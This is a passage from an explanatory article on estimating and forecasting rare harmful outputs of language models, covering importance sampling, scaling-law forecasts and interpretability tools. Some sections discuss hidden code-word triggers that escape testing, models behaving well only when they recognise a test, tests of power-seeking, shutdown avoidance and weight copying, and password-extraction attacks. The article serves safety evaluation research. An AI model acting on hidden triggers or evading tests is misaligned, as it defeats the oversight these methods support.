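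This agreement also suggests that the harmful labels did not come mainly from the judge mislabelling ordinary refusals. Occasional mistakes of that kind would show up among 10,000 replies from the original model but seldom among 1,000 from a variant that refuses less. The variant would then give lower estimates, but for most requests the two models' estimates nearly matched. The comparison can't rule out that the judge mistook cooperative but useless answers for harmful ones, because both samples would contain the same error.

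### Failures that the variant does not share

Importance sampling can also give a wrong estimate with no visible sign of error. Suppose the original model gives harmful replies of two kinds, lists of instructions and stories containing the same information, and each kind has a probability of 0.00005. The variant writes the lists in 20% of its replies but the stories no more often than before. In 1,000 replies, the tester sees about 200 lists with nearly equal weights and reports a failure rate of 0.00005, half the true value. About one such experiment in 20 would include a story, whose weight of 1 would raise the estimate to about ten times the true value. The estimates would be correct on average over many experiments, but almost every individual estimate would be too low.

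Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage and point out that a sample's importance weights cannot reveal failures missing from the sample. They make their variant by training the model to produce the rare event more often, with a penalty for differing from the original model. The penalty increases when the importance weights become too uneven.

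They also criticise the usual way of checking such methods. Since Angell and colleagues compare their estimates with 10,000 ordinary replies, the smallest nonzero rate they can check is 1 in 10,000. A single harmful reply in 10,000 is consistent with any true rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Some published estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, and the experiment cannot confirm them.

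Yang and colleagues chose events whose true probability they could calculate, such as a particular token appearing somewhere in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. A model computes the probability of every token at each step, so even texts without the token help estimate its probability. They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion weights. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, 95% of the estimates from 128 samples were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. Ordinary sampling would need about 3 billion texts for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion event at least once.

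The method saves work only when the event is very rare, because training each variant for the single-token events takes 38,400 texts. For the rarest of those events, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, training included. For a three-word sequence with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, it took more than twice as much work as ordinary sampling. Training can also target a word much more easily than harmful advice, because it can raise the word's probability directly.

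### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Importance sampling uses only the variant and the original. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use models in between. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, blends the scores (logits) that the two models give each possible next token:

blended score = α × original score + (1 − α) × less safe score.

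With α = 0, the result is the less safe model, and with α = 1 it is the original. The model answers harmful requests less often as α rises. Pernice and Aranguri found that once this rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line. They measure the rate where it is high enough to observe directly, fit a line to its logarithm and extend the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

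For example, if a blended model answers a request 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% of the time at α = 0.7, the rate falls tenfold with each step of 0.1. Extending the line to the original model (α = 1) gives a predicted rate of 1 in 100,000, even if no harmful reply from that model has been sampled.

The tests used Qwen 3 4B and a version of it without the refusal direction. The program starts at α = 0.95 and works down in steps of 0.05, with ten replies at each step, until the model answers at least half the time. It then works back up with 13 to 100 replies per step and stops when it gets no harmful replies.

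Extending a line magnifies small errors. In the example, 1% of 100 replies is one reply, and if chance had produced two, the predicted rate for the original model would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 16 in 100,000. Fits with more points are less sensitive, but a few harmful replies can still change the prediction a lot.

Pernice and Aranguri tested whether Logit Path Extrapolation could pick out risky requests. From a set of 200 harmful requests, they kept those that Qwen never answered in 100 attempts. They then checked how well Logit Path Extrapolation and ordinary sampling each separated the requests that Qwen answered at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never answered. Logit Path Extrapolation did as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies.

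This test measures how well the method ranks the predicted rates, not whether they are correct, so a method whose estimates were all ten times too high would get the same score. The test is also sensitive to the judge's errors, because one false alarm in 100,000 replies puts a request in the wrong group. The method beat importance sampling, but that comparison used replies from the fully altered model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues rely on, so it doesn't establish that the method is better than their version.

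Pernice and Aranguri name two limits. The tester needs another model in which the behaviour is more common, and the straight line is an observation that may not hold in other settings. Developers can often find such a model, since they usually have versions with less safety training. But they can check whether the line holds only where the failure is common enough to measure directly, and those are the cases where they least need the method.

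### Sampling without a less safe variant

Weighted ensemble sampling avoids the need for a variant by pausing replies partway through and choosing which ones to continue. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method from simulations of molecules. With a budget of 1,024 replies, the program starts all 1,024 and gives each a weight of 1/1,024. After some tokens, it groups the unfinished replies by the similarity of their activations and divides the budget about equally among the groups. If a group contains only one unfinished reply, the program might make 64 copies, each with 1/64 of its weight, and have the model continue each one separately. In crowded groups, it drops some replies and gives their weight to the others. Later, it groups the replies by the judge's score instead.

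At the end, the program adds up the weights of the harmful replies to get its estimate. The estimate is right on average no matter how the program forms the groups, but good groups make it more precise. The method works because activations can indicate early in a reply how the text will continue.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with that of Angell and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, averaging five runs of 1,024 replies for each request. The last column below, calculated from the failure rates, adds the typical error of ordinary sampling with the same total number of replies.

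| Topic of the request | Failure rate in 10,000 ordinary replies | Error, Angell and colleagues' method | Error, weighted ensemble | Typical error, ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 31% | 14% | 9% |
| Harassment | 3.79% | 44% | 16% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% | 28% |

Neither method clearly beats ordinary sampling here, because these failures are not rare enough. The comparison is also a weak test of importance sampling, which can save work only if the variant fails more often than the original model. For disinformation, the variant produced harmful replies 2.3% of the time, slightly less often than the original, so the large errors may reflect poor tuning in this experiment.

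For a rarer event, a toxic continuation that a small story-writing model produces about once in 80,000 attempts, the best weighted ensemble needed roughly half as many samples as ordinary sampling, a modest saving. Liu and colleagues also broadened the definition of toxic text after sampling. Estimates from weighted ensembles guided by activations stayed within about 2% of the reference for the broadest definition, while methods that sampled from a distribution tuned to the old definition missed about 60% of the newly defined failures. A developer whose safety rules change could therefore reuse the weighted samples instead of starting again.

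Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a method from statistical physics to study how often a story-writing model with 8 million weights writes something very hard to read. Their program cuts a complete story at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. It tends to keep the new version if it is harder to read and discard it if it is easier. The program repeats this many times, gradually strengthening the preference for difficult text, and then corrects for that preference to recover the original probabilities.

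According to the lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 8 million generations were enough to study texts with an estimated probability of one in a hundred trillion. Many of the sampled texts repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the model assigned them a surprisingly high probability. A developer could therefore catch many of them by counting repeated tokens, without waiting for the whole text to score its readability.

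The smallest estimates are uncertain, though. Dorman and colleagues found that some estimates in the tail differed by nearly as much as their own value between full runs and runs of half the length, but they think the order of magnitude is probably right. Readability also suits the method because a text can become harder to read in small steps. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on the appearance of particular tokens, it found no cases of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, even with 38% more computing than their own method used. It works by small edits, and there may be no gradual path from an ordinary text to one with the right token.

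*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also relies on intermediate steps. Its method, RareTrap, defines a series of increasingly severe events and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each to the next. If each of six steps has a probability of one in ten, the final event has a probability of one in a million, but each step is common enough to measure. The method requires a measure of severity that distinguishes a near miss from a safe result. Many failures, such as an agent deleting a database, have no obvious measure like this.

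### What a fixed prompt leaves out

An exact failure rate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the rate for the same request in other words. Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. The rewordings often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In a subset of 100 requests, each tried 100 times, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the riskiest rewordings of each. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%. Choosing the worst of 25 versions exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording, but a persistent user can also try 25 versions.

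These experiments estimate q(x) from the earlier formula, the elicitation probability of a prompt that the tester has already chosen. They do not show how often people send such prompts, or find prompts that nobody thought to test. If a failure depends on a code word, 10,000 replies to a prompt without the word will all look normal. Testing a less safe variant of the model may not help either. Weakening a model's tendency to refuse reveals requests that the original might occasionally answer, but it need not activate a hidden behaviour unrelated to refusal.

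Most of the models in these experiments are also small and open. Only GPT-4o, in Broadwater's stress test, was a leading commercial model in its time. Importance sampling requires the probability of every token, and steering requires access to activations, so usually only the company that owns a closed model can apply the method of Angell and colleagues to it.

Angell and colleagues left out conversations with several turns and models that reason at length before answering, because of the computation required. Their formulas extend to both, but the weights for longer texts are calculated by multiplying more token probabilities together, so they tend to be more uneven. An agent that works for hours writes far more tokens than a chatbot answering one question, and each run takes much more computation. Importance sampling would therefore be most valuable for such agents, but these experiments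 do not show that it would still save computation on texts that long.

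## Forecasting failures on prompts that were never tested

Sampling a prompt thousands of times shows how risky that prompt is, but users will send millions of prompts that nobody has tested. In February 2025, a team led by Erik Jones at Anthropic proposed a way to forecast how risky the worst of them will be. Their method starts from each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour (q(x) in the earlier formula). These probabilities distinguish a prompt that fails once in 1,000 replies from one that fails once in a billion, even though a tester who took one reply to each would probably see no failure from either.

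Anthropic forecasts three quantities for a set of n prompts. The worst-prompt risk is the highest elicitation probability in the set. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 10%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every prompt once:

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ).

These can give very different pictures of the same model:

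| 1,000 prompts | Worst-prompt risk | Share of prompts above 10% | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt fails half the time, the others never | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Every prompt fails once in 1,000 replies | 0.1% | 0% | 63% |

All three forecasts rely on one function, Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The riskiest of n prompts should have a probability near Q(n). The forecast behaviour frequency is 1/n, where n is the value at which Q(n) equals the threshold. To forecast the aggregate risk, a program draws many random elicitation probabilities, using the test results for ordinary prompts and the forecast for prompts rarer than any in the test.

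### The scaling law

The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score is about −2.9 when p is 10^−8 and 0.37 when p is one half, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The central mathematical assumption is that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

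The motivation comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. The line fits the Gumbel type, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the plot is straight over a useful range. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that the tail of an ordinary bell curve is not straight on this plot, although its maxima are also of the Gumbel type.

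If the line holds, Q(n) follows in two steps. One prompt in n scores above the score of Q(n), so S is 1/n there, and

−ln n = aψ + b, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

By the definition of the score, −ln p equals e^(−ψ). Substituting gives

−ln Q(n) = e^((ln n + b)/a) = K × n^(−c),

where K is e^(b/a) and c is −1/a, a positive number. This is a power law. Whenever n grows tenfold, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor.

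Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10^−6. Then −ln p has fallen from 18.4 to 13.8, or by a quarter, and the law predicts that it will fall by another quarter with each further factor of ten. The exponent of ten falls in the same proportion, which makes the forecast easy to calculate by hand:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt |
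|---|---|---|
| 100 | −8 | 0.00000001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | −6 | 0.000001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | −4.5 | 0.00003 |
| 100,000 | −3.4 | 0.0004 |
| 1 million | −2.5 | 0.003 |
| 1 billion | −1.1 | 0.09 |

A tester with 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failures here, but a million prompts should include one that fails about once in 340 replies. Continuing to subtract two from the exponent would give a probability of 1 at a million prompts and impossible probabilities above 1 for larger numbers of prompts.

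Anthropic's printed formula for the score has ln n − b, but the algebra gives ln n + b. In this example b is about −28, so the printed sign would put the riskiest of 10,000 prompts at 99% instead of 0.003%. The reported forecasts could hardly have been accurate with that error, so it is probably a misprint.

The real method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test set rather than to two points. With 1,000 test prompts, these ten scores range in rarity from about one in 100 to one in 1,000. The fit therefore covers only a tenfold range of rarity, and forecasts for anything rarer than one in 1,000 are extrapolations.

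### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, Anthropic chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts per question, each meant to draw out the answer. For each prompt, the researchers calculated the probability that a model would reply with one fixed sentence containing that answer, which takes a single pass through the model. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They then used the results from 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

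For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table converts the average errors, which they measured in powers of ten, into factors:

| Quantity | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |

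The behaviour-frequency test used the probability of a key word in the sentence, since the whole sentence was rarely likely enough to cross a threshold. Its result is the most impressive of the three, because the forecasts were for thresholds that prompts crossed so rarely that the test set could not be expected to include an example.

Anthropic's summary of the work highlights that forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Over all combinations of sizes, the figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of 47, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 2,000 on average.

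The line through the top ten underestimated the worst-prompt risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the line tends to overestimate. Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of this bias to how the method ranks the test prompts. It treats the riskiest of 1,000 prompts as a one-in-1,001 case, but on a logarithmic scale that prompt is rarer on average. The error makes the risk appear to grow too quickly with the number of prompts. Even if the tail were perfectly straight, the average forecast for 100,000 prompts, made from 1,000, would match the true expected worst score among 460,000.

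The probability of one fixed sentence is a crude measure of danger, since a model can give the same information in many other words. Anthropic ran a smaller test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each of 10,000 prompts 100 or 500 times, and a reply counted as a failure if it contained the key word. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In some trials, no test prompt produced the key word more than half the time but a deployment prompt did, and the method forecast this in 75% of those trials. The probabilities of producing the key word were much higher than those of producing a fixed sentence, which leaves less room for errors of many powers of ten. Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, and Angell and colleagues suggest their importance-sampling estimates as a substitute that needs less.

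The researchers also tested whether the method could predict misaligned choices. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 107 multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's own weights elsewhere. They combined these questions with 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer uses to set up a model as, say, a sales or medical assistant. The method's forecast for the worst system prompt was wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell-curve forecast. The advantage was smaller when no tested system prompt had made the model prefer the bad answer, which is when a forecast matters most. In those cases the errors were 14 and 18 points. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what a model does when it can act freely.

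### How far the line can be extended

The deployment sets in these tests were at most about 1,000 times as large as their test sets. Anthropic argues that forecasting for billions of prompts needs only slightly more extrapolation on the logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating across six factors of ten, and the effect of a small error in the slope grows with that distance.

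In the worked example, suppose the riskiest of the 1,000 test prompts had by chance been 2.5 times less risky or 2.5 times riskier. The forecast for a million prompts would be 0.05% or 1.2% instead of 0.3%. For a billion prompts, it would be 2% or 22%. Fitting the line to ten prompts instead of two makes the forecast steadier, but Anthropic acknowledges that the results are still sensitive to which prompts are in the test set.

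A rough forecast is safer to use for comparing options than for setting an absolute limit. Anthropic tested such comparisons in red teaming, where a fixed budget buys either many attack prompts from a cheaper model or fewer from a better one. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

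### What a separate trigger does to the fit

The forecasts assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Anthropic did not test what happens when they don't. Developers can draw test prompts from past conversations or a small trial release, but attackers change their prompts in response to the model, and users find new things to do with it.

The forecast can fail even when the test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, if the test set is too small to contain every important kind of prompt. Suppose the prompts in the worked example behave as the table predicts, except that one in 100,000 contains a code word that makes the model fail 90% of the time. There is a 99% chance that none of the 1,000 test prompts contains the code word, in which case the forecast for a million prompts is still 0.003. But about ten of those million prompts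 would contain it, so the true worst-prompt risk is 0.9, or 300 times the forecast.

The ten highest test scores could lie on a straight line, and the tester would have no reason to doubt the fit. Srivastava's argument about hidden switches also applies here. If the code word that triggers the switch isn't in the test set, a model with the switch and a model without it have the same elicitation probabilities on every test prompt, so they get the same forecast. If a test prompt contains the code word, that prompt's elicitation probability reveals the problem directly and the tester hardly needs to extrapolate.

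Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast's error into noise, the curvature of the tail, and the effect of a rare kind of prompt missing from the test set. A missing kind always lowers the forecast. Curvature can shift it either way, depending on whether scores grow faster or slower than the line as prompts get rarer.

They then tried the method on real WildChat messages that were marked as toxic. They defined the risk as the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion weights, and the forecast was too low for every one. In an example chosen to show a large error, the forecast from 250 test prompts was about 60 times too low for the riskiest of 2,050 others. The researchers had split the messages at random, so a change in distribution can't explain the error.

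Anthropic's forecasts had mostly been too high. One plausible reason for the difference is that a single model wrote all of Anthropic's prompts for a given question from the same few instructions, whereas real users' prompts are much more varied. If so, the misuse results are a better guide to one style of attack than to a chatbot's whole traffic.

### Training a model to fail more predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. Their training procedure repeatedly splits a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, makes the forecast, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the forecast's error.

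They tried it on a small model told to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks tailored to the model, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. On the toxic WildChat messages, a gentler version of the training that changed the model very little reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

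Aiming only for accurate forecasts is dangerous, because a model that fails reliably is also easy to forecast. In one run without a safeguard, the highest probability of a password leak rose from about 11% to over 50% while the forecasts improved. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment aimed at raising a prompt's risk. The risk score covers only the first token of the reply, so a model might also learn to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. It leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards.

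The training prompts had to include the rare attacks, and the new test sets contained only the kinds of prompts used in training. The procedure therefore helps a developer who can collect rare prompts once and then needs many forecasts from small samples, but it offers no obvious protection against a trigger that nobody has sampled.

### Searching for inputs or modelling activations

An earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), studied the related problem of how often a random input makes a model produce a particular output. The models always chose the most probable token, so each input either produced the output or did not. In the earlier formula, this means every q(x) was 0 or 1, and the quantity to estimate was *e* itself.

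Wu and Hilton tested the estimation methods on small transformers with one, two or four layers. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal digits, English words or fragments of computer code. For each kind of input, they picked 256 tokens that a model would output with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs. The estimation methods could use only about 65,000 runs. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would have a 0.7% chance of seeing a one-in-ten-million event.

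One approach searches for inputs that produce the target token. It estimates how much each token replacement would raise the target's score, samples the helpful replacements more often, and uses importance sampling to correct for the resulting bias. A simple version adjusts each position in the input separately. A more complex version changes one token at a time and evaluates the whole input, so it can find combinations, such as two identical tokens at the end.

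The other approach fits a distribution to the model's activations and does not need an input that produces the target. It is like estimating how many people are both taller than 1.95 metres and born on 29 February. A sample of 5,000 people may contain nobody who is both. But if one person in 100 is that tall and one in 1,461 has that birthday, multiplying gives one in 146,100. This works because height and birthday are unrelated, but it would be badly wrong for height and shoe size, which are correlated.

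Wu and Hilton split each activation from the last layer into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. They then combined every part with every remainder, which turned 65,000 activations into about 4 billion artificial ones, and counted how many would produce the target. The resulting estimate is right if the two parts are independent, but they only made sure that the parts were uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

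Both kinds of input search gave better estimates than recombining activations, which in turn gave better estimates than ordinary sampling. The simple search worked best on the smaller models and the elaborate search worked best on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is nevertheless more interested in modelling activations, because a search can fail completely when the right inputs are too hard to find. ARC gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into 256 random-looking bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the output as random immediately gives that output a probability of 1 in 2^256.

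ARC hopes such estimates could eventually expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The tester would choose a distribution broad enough to give every input the model might receive in use some probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action. That chance could be extremely small. If the distribution picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, a particular three-token code word would appear at a given position with probability 10^−15, a million times smaller than the smallest value in Wu and Hilton's tests. Recombination also relies on activations the tester has sampled. If a trigger moves the activations to a region that no sample reached, the estimate for that region is based on inputs without the trigger.

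Wu and Hilton name two further limits. The first is that real prompts don't consist of independent random tokens. The second is that the estimators do not yet handle long outputs, which harmful plans and subtly faulty code involve, while a developer worried about a single token could block it.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

An input search estimates a probability by averaging over the inputs it tries. Only inputs that produce the target add to the average, so the estimate is zero if the search finds none. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this often happens for the rarest tokens. Searching over text is difficult because a program must replace whole tokens and cannot change an input slightly in a promising direction.

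Activations are lists of numbers, so a program can change them gradually. This lets Parulekar and Liu apply adaptive multilevel splitting, an established method for rare events that other researchers had applied to image classifiers. The method requires a score for how close an activation is to producing the target. Their score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the model outputs the target when the score is above zero.

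Suppose the program starts with 1,000 activations from a distribution fitted to those of ordinary inputs. It proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the median score, discards the 500 activations below it and replaces them with copies of the others.
2. It makes many small random changes to the activations, rejecting any that would take the score back below the median. It also favours changes that keep the activations typical of the fitted distribution.
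3. It repeats both steps with the new, higher median until the threshold reaches zero.

As with RareTrap, the estimate is the product of the steps' probabilities. Each round halves the estimate, so 20 rounds give (1/2)^20, or about one in a million.

The result is only as accurate as the fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu chose one with heavier tails than a bell curve, which reduced the typical error score in their tuning runs about fivefold. Their distribution still treats the dimensions of the activations as independent, after a rescaling that removes correlations. Some estimates for hexadecimal inputs were far too low because the tails did not match. The program can also reach activations that no text would produce. Parulekar and Liu, like Wu and Hilton, tested only transformers with up to four layers.

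### When a biased estimate is preferable

On Wu and Hilton's test problems, splitting gave estimates that centred on the true probabilities but scattered widely. Recombining activations gave less scattered estimates, but they were usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Which method is better depends on the consequences of a wrong estimate. An underestimate can lead a developer to release a model with a dangerous fault, and an overestimate can cause a false alarm or send auditors to the wrong place.

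Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with a formula called the Itakura–Saito loss:

r − ln(r) − 1, where r = true probability / estimate.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate. It is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. Suppose estimator A is five times too low in half of its attempts and five times too high in the other half, while estimator B is always six times too high. A symmetric score, such as the squared error in powers of ten, favours A, but the Itakura–Saito loss favours B:

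| Estimator | Average squared error in powers of ten | Average Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|
| A: five times too low or too high | 0.49 | 1.60 |
| B: always six times too high | 0.61 | 0.96 |

Parulekar and Liu saw the same reversal. When the penalties for both kinds of error were roughly equal, splitting did better than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer model. Recombination did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily.

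The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester in a real case wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu's scoring rule gives a zero estimate a large but finite penalty and has a setting for how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. Someone has to choose that setting, and a developer would presumably choose differently when checking for help with biological weapons than when checking for rude replies.

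The scores are also less precise for the rarest tokens than they appear. A one-in-a-billion token occurs only about four times in the 4.3 billion reference runs, so the reference probability is itself uncertain by nearly half. Parulekar and Liu found that this noise was small compared with the scatter of the estimates, but large enough to affect scores for the rarest tokens.

Both recombination and Anthropic's forecasts tend to overestimate. Schwarzer and Niekum advise against relying on this as a safety margin, because the size of the overestimate varies with the shape of the tail and the number of prompts. They would rather have an accurate forecast to which the developer deliberately adds a margin.

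## What inspecting a model's activations can and cannot show

A forecast from a sample goes wrong when the sample lacks the kind of prompt that causes the failure. Reading a model's internal state might avoid this problem. Anyone who has a model's weights can record every activation it computes exactly, so Aurelius' first reason why failures go unnoticed, that nobody can look directly inside a model, is not literally true. The difficulty is working out what the activations mean. *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its research, says of AI models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Researchers can still answer some narrower questions, such as whether a model is refusing a request.

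### Three features in two dimensions

Imagine a layer whose activations consist of only two numbers, so that each activation is a point on a sheet of paper. The model has to keep track of three features of a text: whether it concerns animals (A), banking (B) or chemistry (C). It can represent each feature by an arrow of length 1 from the centre of the sheet, like clock hands pointing to 12, 4 and 8. With the horizontal coordinate first, the arrows are

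A = (0, 1), B = (0.87, −0.5), C = (−0.87, −0.5).

When a feature is present, the model adds that feature's arrow to the activation. The three features share only two dimensions, which is called superposition. Neither coordinate stands for a single feature. The vertical coordinate, for example, is 1 for a text about animals and −0.5 for a text about either banking or chemistry.

A later layer can still recover the features. It computes a score for each feature by multiplying the activation by the feature's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results. A text about animals scores 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so the layer only has to ignore negative scores. A text about animals and banking has the activation (0.87, 0.5), which scores 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −1 for C, so the layer finds the right features at half their strength. If all three features are present, the arrows cancel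 out and the activation is (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of them.

Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from signal processing that if only a few features are active at a time, the number of features that can be recovered exactly grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But exact recovery requires activations without noise. If two features' arrows are 10 degrees apart instead of 120, a little noise can make one feature look like the other.

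A model can save space by letting features overlap if they seldom occurred together in training. Some rare failures may happen when an unusual prompt combines these features.

In real models, a single unit can respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes a unit in an image-and-text model that responds most strongly to squares, circles and the colour pink. The paper suggests that if one unit responds to both "red" and "square", the model may confuse a red circle with a green square.

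### Separating the features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on a model's activations, that tries to rebuild each activation from a few active units. It usually has many more units than the activation has numbers. In a simple version, training minimises the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …),

where a is the activation, â is the rebuilt version, each f is the strength of one unit (never negative), and λ is the price of using units. The left-hand term penalises errors and the right-hand term penalises using many units.

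In the clock example, an autoencoder with three units would ideally learn arrows pointing to 12, 4 and 8. It would then split the activation (0.87, 0.5) into the arrows for animals and banking. People label each unit by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. They don't need to decide in advance what to look for, which is the method's main attraction.

The rebuilt activations are incomplete, though. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced activations in GPT-4 with versions rebuilt by a 16-million-unit autoencoder. GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The autoencoder evidently left out information that affects GPT-4's predictions, and nobody can find that information by inspecting the autoencoder's units.

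Even a perfect reconstruction would not prove that the units are the model's own features. Arrows pointing to 2, 6 and 10 can also rebuild every point on the sheet. With these arrows, a text about banking alone takes two units, but a text about both animals and banking takes only one. If those two topics usually occur together, the penalty for using more units favours the wrong arrows. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) argues more generally that accurate reconstruction does not by itself show what a feature is or whether the model uses it.

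A probe is simpler. It uses one direction in latent space, learned from labelled examples, and flags activations that extend far enough along it. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than classifiers built on autoencoder features. The autoencoder classifiers did particularly badly on kinds of prompts missing from the training data. The team then gave research on autoencoders a lower priority.

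Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected individual units of a model that seemed related to harm and used them as detectors, without any training. These detectors generally worked better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A probe is therefore the natural choice for a failure that a developer can already illustrate. Autoencoders remain attractive for failures that nobody has thought to label, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 still called them a valuable tool.

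### Whether single neurons are readable after all

Some researchers now think the field gave up too early on individual neurons, the units inside each layer. A neuron computes one number from the incoming activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the activation. These researchers argue that neurons could therefore have clear meanings even though the coordinates of the activations passed between layers do not.

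Cammarata makes the boldest version of this claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026. Cammarata helped discover the example that introduced many researchers to superposition, in which an image model seemed to store a car feature among neurons for dogs, but now considers it a misreading. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and the essay counts each sign as a separate "pole". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

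Cammarata acknowledges that the exact percentage depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before the researcher ignores it. Cammarata works for Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability research, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

Independent evidence supports part of this. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automatic description of when the neuron activates did not mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once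 about 1% of the time or less.

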